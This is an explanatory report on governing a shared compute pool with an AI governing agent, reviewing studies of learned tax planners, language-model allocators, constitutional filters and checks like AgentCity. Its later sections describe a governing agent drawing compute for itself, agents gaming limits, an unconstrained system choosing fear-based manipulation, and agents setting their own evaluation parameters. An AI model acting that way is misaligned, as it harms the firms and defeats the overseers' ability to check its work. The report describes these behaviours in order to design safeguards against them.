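Some high-earning agents learned to reduce their tax by concentrating their work in certain years, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. This works when the rate drops as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. The planner's schedule had such a drop, with its highest rates on middle incomes. The agents didn't do this under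 the American schedule, where rates only rise with income.

The planner still improved welfare, because it had trained against agents that were looking for ways to pay less. The three firms should test a quota rule the same way, by having a few agents try to get around it before it takes effect.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a tax could hurt agents who didn't pay it. When the rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling them. The Saez formula assumes that each taxpayer responds independently, so it misses this effect. The same could happen among firms that supply one another, where a quota cut aimed at A could leave C without work.

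Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

### Larger simulations and hidden skills

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and the simulated agents could respond only in ways the designers had allowed for.

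Later researchers mainly made the simulations larger. A 2024 project that Rawat describes modelled an economy calibrated to American data, and its households also learned to avoid tax. Rawat gives its size as ten thousand households in one passage and a hundred agents in another. In a 2025 successor with 1,000 households, the learned policy raised output per person to four times its level under the Saez formula and 19 times its level under the 2022 American tax schedule. Gains that large are probably due more to the simulation's design than to the real effects of American taxes.

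Knowing when learning has finished is still a problem at larger scale. Rawat points out that these methods have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, where neither the planner nor the agents could do better by changing course. Researchers usually stop when further training no longer changes the policy. Training could also settle on different policies from different starting points, and the studies Rawat reviews on this point did not test for that. If the three firms use a learned allocator, they should train it several times from different starting points and compare the resulting quotas.

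Other work tries to infer what the agents conceal. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, built a planner that estimates each agent's hidden skill from its behaviour and uses the estimate to predict how the agent will respond to a policy. In a four-agent version of the AI Economist's economy, it achieved much more equality than a standard learning planner at about the same productivity. A governing agent could likewise estimate the three firms' productivity from their records instead of asking them. But if the objective rewarded firms for appearing less productive, a firm that knew about the estimates might slow its agents down.

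Some of these simulations also use language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) simulates households with language-model agents instead of fixed rules, and *LLM Economist* (2025) uses such agents to design economic policy for large simulated populations.

### Learning a rule that people vote for

The AI Economist's designers chose its measures of welfare. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid that choice by training a system to win votes.

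The experiment used an investment game for four people. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a "referee" shared it out. The hard part is choosing how to share it. Suppose one player has ten coins, the others have two each, and all of them contribute everything. The 16 coins grow to 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4 coins, while a split in proportion to contributions gives the richest player 16 and the others 3.2 each.

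The equal split encourages free riding, because a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of it. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. A third scheme pays players for the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a poor player who gives two coins out of two earns as much as a rich player who gives ten out of ten. But under this scheme rich players did not learn to contribute more, which left less to share.

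Koster and colleagues collected games played by people and trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted. A reinforcement-learning system then searched for the sharing rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played under both this rule and a rival one, then voted on which to use for a final round with real money at stake. The chance of playing under each rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The researchers added these games to the training data and repeated the process.

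| Rival to the AI's scheme | Votes for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66% |
| Payment by coins contributed | 61% |
| Payment by fraction contributed | 55% |
| An AI scheme trained on players who only maximise their own return | 57% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training, paid £2 per vote | 63% |

The winning scheme largely paid people by the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It had no clear lead in the most unequal games, where the rich player had ten coins and the others had two or four each. In those games it won 47% of the votes against payment by fraction contributed, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

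The scheme trained on purely self-interested players showed that a rule can favour most voters and still leave them worse off. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mostly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less than under the winning scheme.

### What a majority leaves unprotected

The poorer players in this game always outnumbered the richer one, so a system that sought votes could win them by looking after the poorer players. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings such a system could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

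C could be the minority in the shared pool, left with nothing if A and B split the pool between themselves. A and B would each get 5,500 units. A would then produce 16,500 documents instead of the 11,000 it would produce under equal shares, and B would produce 11,000 instead of 7,333. Both would gain 50%, so both would vote for this division. A system trained to win the firms' votes could find it without any instruction to harm C.

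Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, as laws do. A fixed floor would protect C more reliably, since a learning system can offset a penalty in its objective by winning enough extra votes. A two-to-one vote must also not be able to override the floor. Votes remain useful above the floor, for example to choose between two ways of sharing spare units after the firms have tried both.

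Systems that learn from people can also be trained on objectives other than votes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later trained a planner to maximise players' combined return in a game where people could keep the resources they received or give some back with interest (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). The earlier team had stressed that it was offering a research method, not "AI government", and that elected people should still decide which policies to carry out.

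### Language models as sole allocators

A firm that buys a governing agent today will probably get a general-purpose language model with written instructions, not a planner trained for one economy. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 such models divide work when the model alone decides.

The allocator hands out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. If a model answers wrongly, the allocator may give the question to another. Receiving a question counts as a benefit, like a chance to work. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, which depends on the length of the answers. Shi and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every model receives the same number of questions and rises toward one as the questions go to fewer models.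 Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient, and the overall score is fairness times efficiency.

This measure of fairness, the Gini coefficient, is calculated from what recipients are given, not what they achieve. For the three firms, it is zero when quotas are equal and 0.24 when quotas are set so that every firm ends up with the same number of documents. The firms would have to decide whether they want equal quotas or equal output before using such a score.

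| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the recipient with the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Always choose from the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring language model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

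The two simplest deliberate rules each beat all 20 language models, and random choice beat 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards efficiency at the expense of equality. But GPT-5-High divided resources much less equally than random choice did and only somewhat more efficiently, while the efficiency rule was nearly three times as efficient as GPT-5-High. The problem seems to be poor judgement about whom to favour more than a preference for efficiency.

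Part of the explanation is that each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability, and some highly regarded models kept giving questions to recipients with good ratings even when those recipients' results were mediocre. The test may also have handicapped the models by showing them only the three most recent turns, although in a real pool a program could supply the running totals. Newer models may do better, but anyone who wants to use one to allocate resources should first show that it beats a simple rule.

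The allocations also shifted with small changes in the instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited the models to one sentence of reasoning, their allocations became less equal and more efficient, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A supplier that shortens an agent's reasoning to save money could therefore change how much each firm receives, even if the stated objective stays the same.

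Shi and colleagues then tried four kinds of persuasion on the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models. Promising a reward for equal division or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average. Citing evidence and social norms raised it by 0.03, and presenting fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.02. Average efficiency fell in every case, most after the promise of a reward. The effects varied widely. A threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, while the promise of a reward lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's by 0.09. The paper reports identical results for one model under two of the methods, which may be a copying error.

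The experiment shows that whoever writes the allocator's standing instructions can change the division with a sentence. It does not show that a recipient could do the same by putting a threat in a request, because the persuasion was part of those instructions. The three firms should treat the full text of the instructions as part of the objective and all sign any change to it.

### Fairness when two agents negotiate

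If one model is easily swayed, a second agent with a different outlook might correct it. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested this idea in a simulated hospital. Two language-model agents debated for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients.

One agent consulted documents on an ethical theory, such as maximising expected survival or giving priority to the disadvantaged. Its partner was either a neutral agent with no assigned theory or a biased one told to put patients' age, race, sex or wealth ahead of their medical needs. The agents held 600 debates across 50 groups of patients, six theories and two kinds of partner.

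Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness can emerge from the negotiation even when neither agent is fair alone. Their main results support this only weakly, because they are scores for each agent's own final proposal, not for a joint plan. Under the theory that puts the worst-off patient first, for example, the principled agent's proposal met an average of 67% of that patient's needs when its partner was neutral and 59% when its partner was biased. The biased agent's proposal met 6%. The principled agent resisted much of the bias, but it did worse with the biased partner than with the neutral one in all 30 comparisons in the main results, which cover five of the theories and six measures.

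The measure of need is also crude. It counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so one hour of nursing counts as much as 40.

The agents did not reliably pursue the theory they were given. An agent that consulted documents on maximising expected survival scored 5.17 on that measure, while one that consulted documents on helping the disadvantaged scored 5.54. The second agent also protected the worst-off patient better than the agent given the theory of prioritising that patient. The firms therefore can't assume that a model told to maximise the product of outputs will do so. They should have an ordinary program calculate the quotas from the formula and use the language model for work that needs reading and judgement, such as checking whether a contract really has a Wednesday deadline.

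Chaki and colleagues relate their results to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining several people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect voting rule, but it is no excuse for a biased proposal, and the firms can still agree on a floor.

### How the division goes wrong

Firms may gain by overstating or understating their productivity, depending on the allocation rule. If the agent maximises total output and believes C's false claim to produce four documents per unit, C gets the whole pool and produces 11,000 documents, where A would have produced 33,000. If the agent equalises output, firms gain by understating their productivity. B could claim to produce one document per unit instead of two, and its quota would rise from 3,000 units to 4,714. Under the product rule, neither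 lie would change the quotas, because they don't depend on productivity. This is a strong practical argument for equal shares, though firms could still exaggerate how urgent a job is when they ask to borrow more.

A gap between the units a firm claims to need and its recorded use suggests a false report. If B requests 4,400 units on several days but uses 3,000, the agent should base B's next quota on its recorded use. The agent should look especially for claims that grow when units are scarce. Some gaps will be innocent, since customers cancel orders, so the pattern over a month matters more than a single day.

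Gaming is harder to detect than lying because the figures are true. The firm changes what it does to suit the rule, as the high earners in the AI Economist did when they moved income between years. The grant lets the governing agent release at most 100 units from the reserve for one job, so B might split a 300-unit job into three. If the agent sets quotas by recorded use, B might run pointless jobs to avoid looking idle. If it counts documents, B might process thousands of short ones.

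Gaming often shows up as a cluster of requests just inside a limit, or a sudden change just after a new rule. Suppose one urgent job in 20 needed between 90 and 100 units before a 100-unit limit was introduced, and one in three did a month later. The firms' work has probably not changed that much. The governing agents can respond by counting related jobs as one, then check whether the cluster moves to a new threshold.

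A governing agent might also allocate resources to itself. It needs compute for its own reasoning, and if it draws that compute from the pool, it has a claim on the resource it divides, as the uncapped kings did in SovSim. This could cause harm even if the agent isn't greedy, because an objective that rewards careful decisions could lead it to use more and more compute on deliberation. The people behind the agent might also want a share, and Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results.

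The warning sign here is a growing gap between the units drawn from the pool and the units the firms receive. If the meter records 11,000 units drawn in a day and the firms receive 10,600, then 400 are unaccounted for. A steady gap of 100 a day might be legitimate overhead, but a rise from 100 to 400 without more requests needs an explanation. The firms should also recalculate a sample of quotas from the agreed formula, because a supplier could favour one firm without any units going missing.

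The simplest remedy is to give the governing agent a fixed compute budget outside the pool, which only the three firms can change. They should not set it as low as possible, because the models that Shi and colleagues restricted to one sentence of reasoning divided the work less equally. The firms could run the same past requests with several budgets and choose the smallest budget at which the quotas stop changing.

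## Enforcing constitutional limits and dividing powers

Suppose the three firms have chosen an objective and agreed that each can draw at least 2,500 units a day. C gains little from this minimum if the governing agent can choose to ignore it. C needs a hard limit, a constitutional rule that blocks an action however much output it would add.

### Three ways to hold a limit

The firms could write the 2,500-unit floor into the agent's instructions, or choose a model whose developer trained it to respect such rules. They could put a program between the agent and the meter to reject any quota below the floor. Or they could require the agent to get consent from someone else, such as a panel of people, before changing a quota. The table shows how each method does on the four tests of a credible check when the agent tries to cut C's quota to 2,000 units.

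| Method | Independence | Information | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the agent's training or instructions | No, it works only if the agent complies | Whatever the agent has read | None if the agent ignores it | Immediate, when it works |
| A program outside the agent | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the program or its inputs | Good for what the meter records, poor for reasons | Yes | Yes |
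| Consent from another body | Yes, if its members neither depend on the agent nor gain from the change | Depends on who prepares their papers | Yes, if nothing takes effect without them | Slow |

Text can never pass the test of independence, and a checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference to the model Liu tested. Text is still useful because it can cover things no meter records, such as why the agent moves units. Ghoroghi observes that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone" and regards well-trained agents and outside enforcement as complements.

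A limit enforced by an outside program holds regardless of the agent's character, as the cap did for the GPT-5 bosses in Borah's simulation. But a program can only enforce limits on things it can measure.

People can consider reasons, but they take longer. The delay does not harm C if the old quota stays in force until they agree, but any delay would favour the agent if the new quota took effect unless they objected.

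### A filter for 80 simulated agents

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on an outside filter. Its system, Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance (CMAG), controls the messages that a central language model sends to a population of 80 agents to make them cooperate more. The agents are simulated with equations, not language models. Each has a disposition to cooperate, a susceptibility to influence and a running total of its exposure to messages, and more exposure makes it more likely to cooperate. A few "hub" agents have many more connections than the rest.

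A run lasts 100 time steps, and every ten steps the system goes through the same procedure:

1. The language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads a summary of the population and proposes one influence policy, with a theme, a type of claim and an intensity.
2. The test program adds variants of that policy and some deliberately forbidden ones, to make six candidates.
3. A filter rejects any candidate that appeals to fear, makes exaggerated or misleading claims, or has an intensity above 0.80.
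4. A formula scores the survivors, with credit for expected cooperation and penalties for manipulation risk and pressure on the agents. The system picks the highest score.
5. The system applies the policy at 70% strength and makes the agents' exposure fade faster than usual.

De Curtò and de Zarzà compared this with two simpler arrangements. One used the same filter but then chose the most intense policy that passed. The other had no limits and chose the policy that was expected to produce the most cooperation. They judged all three by a composite score, the cooperation rate multiplied by measures of autonomy, honesty ("integrity") and fairness between hubs and other agents.

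| Measure | Filter and penalised score | Filter only | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| Composite | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |
| Average exposure | 0.135 | 0.370 | 1.235 |
| Inequality of exposure (Gini) | 0.254 | 0.201 | 0.198 |

They conclude that constitutional limits are necessary for ethical cooperation, and that a filter alone is insufficient. The results support much less than that.

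Autonomy is measured as 1 − 0.18q, where q is the population's average of exposure multiplied by susceptibility, and the measure does not include anything the agents decide. The average susceptibility is 0.55, so an average exposure of 0.135 gives an autonomy of about 0.99 and an exposure of 1.235 gives about 0.88, both close to the figures in the table. Anything that cuts exposure therefore raises autonomy by definition, and sending no messages would give a perfect score. All three arrangements used messages, so we can't tell from the experiment how much cooperation the messages added.

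Most of the full system's advantage on the composite score comes from this one measure. Multiplying only cooperation, integrity and fairness gives about 0.752 for the full system, 0.764 for the filter alone and 0.743 with no limits. The full system's lead over no limits shrinks from 15% to about 1%, and the filter alone scores highest.

The penalised score does not clearly improve on the filter either. The two composites, 0.741 and 0.733, differ by 0.008, while each had a standard deviation of more than 0.04 over the last 15 steps of the run. When de Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the averages were 0.737 and 0.726, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large (p = 0.22). The comparison also combines the effect of the scoring formula with the effects of the weaker dose and faster fading. Scoring lowered the average intensity of the chosen policies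 by only 11%, but exposure fell by almost two-thirds, so the other two changes probably caused most of the fall in exposure.

Exposure was also shared less equally under the full system, which had the highest Gini coefficient. The average gap between hubs and other agents shrank from 0.493 with no limits to 0.082 because all agents received much less exposure, but the Gini coefficient depends on relative differences. For example, if two agents' exposures fall from 10 and 6 to 2 and 1, the gap narrows from 4 to 1, but the more exposed agent goes from having about 1.7 times the other's exposure to having twice as much.

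The test was also easy for the filter. It rejected 23 of the 60 candidates, and all 23 exceeded the intensity limit, so the rules on fear and false claims excluded nothing that the limit would have allowed. The test program supplied the forbidden policies, while the language model's own proposals always had a moral theme and factual claims.

One result does apply to a governing agent. Without limits, the system chose a fear-based policy all ten times, although an honest policy was always available. An agent told only to maximise total output would likewise choose the division that leaves C with nothing.

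### The follow-up with language-model agents

*Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) later tested the filter on 30 agents that could judge the messages for themselves. The agents had personalities such as sceptic, conformist and opportunist. A formula set each agent's basic tendency to cooperate, and a language model judged how far a message would shift it. Over five repeats, the composite averaged 0.163 for the full system, 0.167 for the filter alone and 0.011 with no limits.

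The full system and the filter alone did not differ significantly on any measure. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that the hard filter produces the benefit, which corrects the earlier paper's claim that a filter is not enough. This gives the firms a reason to start with a few strict rules and add a scoring formula only if a trial shows that it helps.

This time, measured autonomy was higher without governance (0.842) than under the full system (0.725). The new formula deducts more when a message persuades an agent than when it backfires, and manipulative messages backfired more often. The two studies had opposite results on autonomy largely because they define it differently.

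Without limits, the composite score fell almost to zero because a single misleading policy sets integrity to zero, which makes the whole product zero. If integrity is left out of the formula, the system without limits scores slightly higher than the full one, by 0.012. The study shows that a filter against policies labelled misleading keeps them out. This is useful, but cooperation was not significantly higher, and the agents may have reacted to labels, since approved messages were marked as community-approved and manipulative ones carried an urgent warning.

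The filter also depends on a label that classifies a policy's claims as factual, exaggerated or misleading. A language model writes the message afterwards, and the filter doesn't check it, so a policy labelled factual could still produce a false message. In the compute pool, a program that checks whether a request is marked "urgent: yes" has the same weakness. The firms should tie their hard limits to meter readings, which the requesting firm doesn't supply.

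The filter took less than a microsecond per selection, so a similar check could apply simple rules to every quota change without delaying the pool.

### A verifier for building agents

A program can compare a quota with 2,500 because it already has both numbers. Other harms depend on what happens after an action, so a checker has to predict them. Ghoroghi gives a hypothetical example for his proposed building verifier, a physics simulation placed between the agents and the equipment.

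At 1:20 on a summer afternoon, an agent for the electricity grid offers to pay an office building to use 120 kilowatts less between two and four o'clock. It needs an answer within 60 seconds. The agent that runs the building proposes to cut 150 kilowatts, because a larger cut earns more. It would do this by letting the cooling system's chilled water run three degrees warmer.

An ordinary rule keeps room temperatures between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit to 27°C for paid events. A constitutional rule sets an absolute maximum of 28°C to protect occupants who have no part in the bargain.

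The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C, with a margin of error of one degree, so it uses the worst case of 28.5°C. It refuses the plan 19 seconds after the grid's request and names the rules the plan would break. The building's agent then proposes to start cooling early and let the water run only two degrees warmer, which saves 120 kilowatts. The new prediction is 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the verifier approves the revised plan with 13 seconds to spare.

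Whether a plan passes depends on the margin of error as well as the ceiling. Ghoroghi says real margins for such predictions are commonly larger than one degree. With a two-degree margin, the revised plan could reach 28.9°C and would also fail. A verifier that overestimates its uncertainty blocks harmless plans, while one that underestimates it approves plans that let people overheat. Agents that know the margin can also design their plans to pass narrowly. This plan passes by a tenth of a degree, so an error in the simulation could easily put it over the ceiling. For this reason, Ghoroghi wants the verifier's error record to be open to inspection.

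Blocking actions is an unsuitable way to enforce some rules. Ghoroghi would block an action when the harm is immediate, the people affected cannot renegotiate, and the verifier can finish its check in time. The building's carbon budget doesn't meet these conditions, because one afternoon's emissions add little to the total and the emissions forecast is uncertain. He would instead compare metered emissions with the budget afterwards and penalise persistent overruns.

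The same distinction applies to the pool. A meter can block a breach of C's floor without predicting anything, but whether lending units to B will make C late depends on orders C has not yet received. A program that blocked every loan with some risk of delay would block nearly all of them, so the firms should review lending decisions later from the records.

### AgentCity and the Logic Monopoly

A checker can only enforce the rules it receives, so the firms must also decide who writes them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, uses the term "Logic Monopoly" for when an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. A governing agent that sets quotas, applies them and reports on how well they worked would hold such a monopoly. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) extends the term to a whole society of agents whose planning,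 execution and evaluation are hidden from their owners.

AgentCity divides these jobs among agents, software and people. The agents legislate by deciding how to break up large tasks and on what terms. A proposal needs at least five sponsors. After a debate, the agents rank all the options, and the vote counts only if at least 60% take part. A program checks the winning proposal against the constitution. A clerk agent then copies the proposal's terms into a standard contract, and another check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved. The contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single participant can rewrite.

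Software then executes the contracts. Agents bid for the work, and each must submit a fixed record of what it did before anyone evaluates the result. If an agent departs sharply from its usual behaviour, the software can freeze its work.

An "Override Panel" of human judges can impose or lift freezes, punish an agent's owner and amend the constitution. The panel needs at least five members, and nobody connected to a participating agent may serve. Every agent has a registered human owner, so there is always someone who can pay a penalty.

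The agents may choose a task's budget, deadline and quality standard, but not the parameters by which the system judges them, such as the minimum deposit, the threshold for a freeze and the speed at which reputations change. AgentCity calculates a new reputation as λ × (old reputation) + (1 − λ) × (latest score). If an agent with a reputation of 0.8 does a poor job and scores 0.2, its reputation falls to 0.74 when λ is 0.9, but only to 0.794 when λ is 0.99. Agents that controlled λ could therefore ensure that failures barely lowered their reputations, without falsifying any scores. Likewise, the governing agent in the pool should not choose the measure the firms use to decide whether to renew its grant.

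Ruan and Zhang report no experimental results. They plan to compare the full system with reduced versions in 40 runs, each with 200 agents and 200 rounds. They describe the work as in progress and had run only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. In the main experiment, a fixed program will stand in for the human panel, so even good results would not show that people can do the panel's job.

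The design also has gaps that the firms should avoid copying. Ruan and Zhang write that the automatic check makes unconstitutional laws "impossible, not merely punishable." The check covers a proposal's budget, whether agents have the necessary skills, whether the branches stay separate and whether the tasks fit together, so a proposal that left C's agents with no work could still pass.

The AI clerks are another weak point. They register agents, run the debates, supply the evidence and write the contracts, and Ruan and Zhang assume that they are trustworthy. In Rehm's fishery, votes changed depending on what a law's preview showed, so a clerk that prepared the evidence could influence the result without voting.

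The human panel could easily become a bottleneck. If the software freezes 2% of the 1,440 decisions that a governing agent makes in a day, the panel receives about 29 cases. Five members who each spend ten minutes on every case would need about 24 hours in total. Ruan and Zhang warn that the panel could become a rubber stamp if too few members are competent and honest. They rely on automatic freezes and falling reputations to contain the damage if the panel fails to act. But a freeze also halts useful work, so the firms should reserve the panel for constitutional changes and serious disputes.

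Panel members must also put up deposits, which they can lose for misconduct. For a $700,000 project, seven members would each deposit $100,000, and bribing the five needed for a two-thirds majority would cost at least $500,000. Ruan and Zhang call such bribery economically irrational, but on these figures an attacker who could take the whole $700,000 could still profit. Dividing power also has running costs. Under AgentCity's default settings, the system's monthly income of $51,000 covers only about half of the $98,700 it pays out.

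### Deliberated and evolved constitutions

The firms could search for good rules in a simulation before the agents start work, instead of asking the agents to write them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared these approaches in 180 runs, each with six agents all running on GPT-OSS-120B.

In the deliberation runs, the agents started with no constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and a majority vote decided which to adopt. For the evolved constitutions, a language model generated and revised candidate rules over 30 rounds of search, and the agents received the final version, which was fixed. A control group had no constitution. In every run, an overseer removed the weakest agent every ten turns. The score increased with productivity and survival and decreased with harm.

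The evolved rules did better than deliberation when the agents had to work together. They scored 0.472 to deliberation's 0.376 in a game about contributing to a common fund, and led by a wider margin in a game about gathering resources on a grid. Neither method helped when pairs of agents traded goods without knowing how much the other side valued them.

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the payoffs in the common-fund game. Each player received ten tokens a round and chose how many to put into the fund, which was multiplied by a set number and shared equally. The original multiplier was 1.5, so the group gained when everyone contributed. When it was changed to 0.75, each contributed token lost a quarter of its value, and the group did best by contributing nothing.

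| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved constitution told agents to contribute all ten tokens and punish anyone who gave less. Its score hardly changed, but it fell from the best of the three to the worst because the other groups could adapt, while its agents had to keep contributing to a fund that returned less than they put in. The deliberating agents knew the current multiplier when they wrote their rules, so the comparison would be fairer if the search that produced the evolved constitution had also been rerun at 0.75. It still shows what happens when nobody updates a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

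The evolved rules succeeded partly through punishment. A player could spend one token to make another lose three, and the evolved constitution applied this to players who contributed too little. Niranjani and colleagues report that no group proposed punishment in 30 deliberation runs, and suggest that agents are reluctant to pass sanctions against themselves. Yet their examples of deliberated rules include a 5% penalty for contributing too little, so the finding seems to apply only to paying to punish someone. Only ten of the 30 runs used the common-fund game. The agents in Rehm's fishery drafted harsh laws but usually voted them down, which fits the reluctance explanation better.

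Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with evolved rules and letting agents amend them as conditions change, though they have not tested this. The firms could use both methods to produce drafts, but should make the final decision on constitutional rules themselves. They should also record the conditions each rule assumes. For example, the rule "use every unit before midnight" makes sense while the compute is prepaid, but wastes money if the data centre starts to charge for each unit.

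### Three limits for the shared pool

The firms could begin with these three constitutional limits.

| Limit | What code can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm can draw at least 2,500 units a day, or 23% of the day's pool if that is less | All of it, from the meter | Nothing from day to day |
| The governing agent and its supplier take no units from the pool and earn nothing extra when firms use more | Whether every unit went to one of the 33 listed agents | Whether a contract or shareholding gives the supplier an indirect gain |
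| No standing rule disadvantages a firm without a reason that applies equally to the others | Whether exchanging the firms' names changes the result | Whether neutral wording hides unfair treatment |

Setting the floor as a percentage guards against the brittleness of the evolved constitution. If the data centre cut the pool to 7,000 units, three fixed floors of 2,500 would exceed it by 500. At 23%, each firm would keep 1,610 units, and 2,170 would remain to share.

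The meter must hold back the unused part of each firm's floor. If it checked only C's quota, the other firms could empty the pool before C had used its floor. Suppose C lends one working place to A and one to B, which gives A and B 4,000 units each and leaves C with 2,500. By 6 p.m., A and B have used all of theirs and C has used 1,000. The pool has 2,000 units left, of which 1,500 belong to C's floor and 500 to the reserve for urgent jobs. If B asks for x units, the meter should accept only if 2,000 − x is at least 1,500. This check passes all four tests as long as the data centre controls the meter's program and the governing agent cannot change it.

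Enforcing the limit on the supplier requires a person as well as a program. The meter can block a draw from any account not on the list of agents, but it cannot detect that the supplier owns shares in the data centre. Someone independent of the supplier should read its contracts and ownership records before the firms sign or renew the grant.

The limit on unfair rules depends even more on judgment. If only C runs long jobs, the rule "Jobs longer than six hours run only at night" burdens only C, but exchanging the firms' names would not reveal this because the rule doesn't mention any. A reviewer chosen by all three firms should decide whether there is a good reason for the rule, and the old rule should stay in force until the reviewer approves the new one. This review is separate from any trial or waiting period that the firms require for ordinary policies.

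Only the three firms should be able to amend these limits, with notice and the signature of a named person from each. The governing agent may suggest a change, but neither it nor its supplier should have a vote. In Ghoroghi's building example, the parties can likewise change an ordinary rule by recording their consent, while a constitutional rule also requires notice, agreement from every class of party and human approval. AgentCity instead gives its panel the power to amend. That would suit the pool less well, because C's floor would then depend on people whom A and B might persuade.

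Because all three firms must sign, they also need a fallback for when one of them blocks an urgent change. They could allow any one firm to suspend the governing agent and return the pool to its plain rotation for a few days, with every floor still in place. They should not let two firms tighten the limits without the third, because stricter limits can still harm that firm. Under the earlier productivity figures, raising each floor to 3,000 units would reduce output by 1,500 documents a day, and A would bear the loss.

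Changing the meter's code can also amend the constitution without anyone's signature, so Ghoroghi wants a version history that records every amendment. The firms could also borrow AgentCity's matching check, so that the data centre installs new code only when the code's figures match the signed text. They should then test the meter by submitting a request for A or B to draw one unit too many from C's floor. If the meter allows the draw, it is not enforcing the floor set in the agreement.

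## Approving a change of policy

The constitutional limits allow the governing agent to change ordinary policies. Suppose the firms for now divide all 11,000 units equally, with no reserve, so each has a standing quota of 3,667 units a day. The agent notices that firm C used only 2,600 units a day last month while firm B's jobs waited in a queue. It proposes that any firm using less than 80% of its quota over a month give 20% of that quota to a firm with a queue. C's quota would fall by 733 units to 2,933, still above its floor of 2,500.

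The rule may be sensible, or it may be a mistake because C is about to start its busiest month. It should have to pass more checks than a one-day loan, because a bad loan is over by midnight but the rule would apply until somebody changed it.

### From proposal to automatic lapse

The firms could require eight steps, in this order. The times are only examples.

| Step | What it catches | What it costs |
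|---|---|---|
| Proposal: the agent files the exact rule, its reasons and its figures | Rules that nobody can justify, and wrong figures | Somebody's time to read it |
| Notice: the firms have seven days to respond | Facts the agent lacks, such as an order C expects | A week's wait |
| Simulation: a program applies the rule to past requests, during the notice period | Mistakes in the arithmetic, and breaches of a floor | Compute, and a person to check the program |
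| Limited trial: two agents from each firm follow the rule for 14 days | Faulty software, and reactions that old records cannot show | Possible harm to those six agents' jobs |
| Consent or veto: the firms decide | A loss for one firm hidden in a gain for the group | Bargaining, and sometimes a good rule blocked |
| Delay: the approved rule waits three days | Late discoveries, and approval won by a trick | Three days of any benefit |
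| Review: the firms compare results with the forecast after 30 days | Rules that work badly in practice | Another round of reading |
| Lapse: the rule ends after 60 days unless the firms renew it | Rules that everyone has forgotten | A useful rule may end by oversight |

C's quota could not fall for at least 24 days after the proposal. That is too slow for trivial adjustments, so the firms might let quota changes of up to 2% skip the trial. They would have to count such changes cumulatively, because ten successive cuts of 2% reduce a quota by 18%.

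Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchains, have tried similar procedures with real money at stake. Members of a DAO vote with tokens, and programs often count the votes and carry out the result. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) describes the steps that Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used until late 2022. A proposer started a public discussion, held an informal poll, submitted audited code and then called a binding vote. If the vote passed, a program installed the code two days later.

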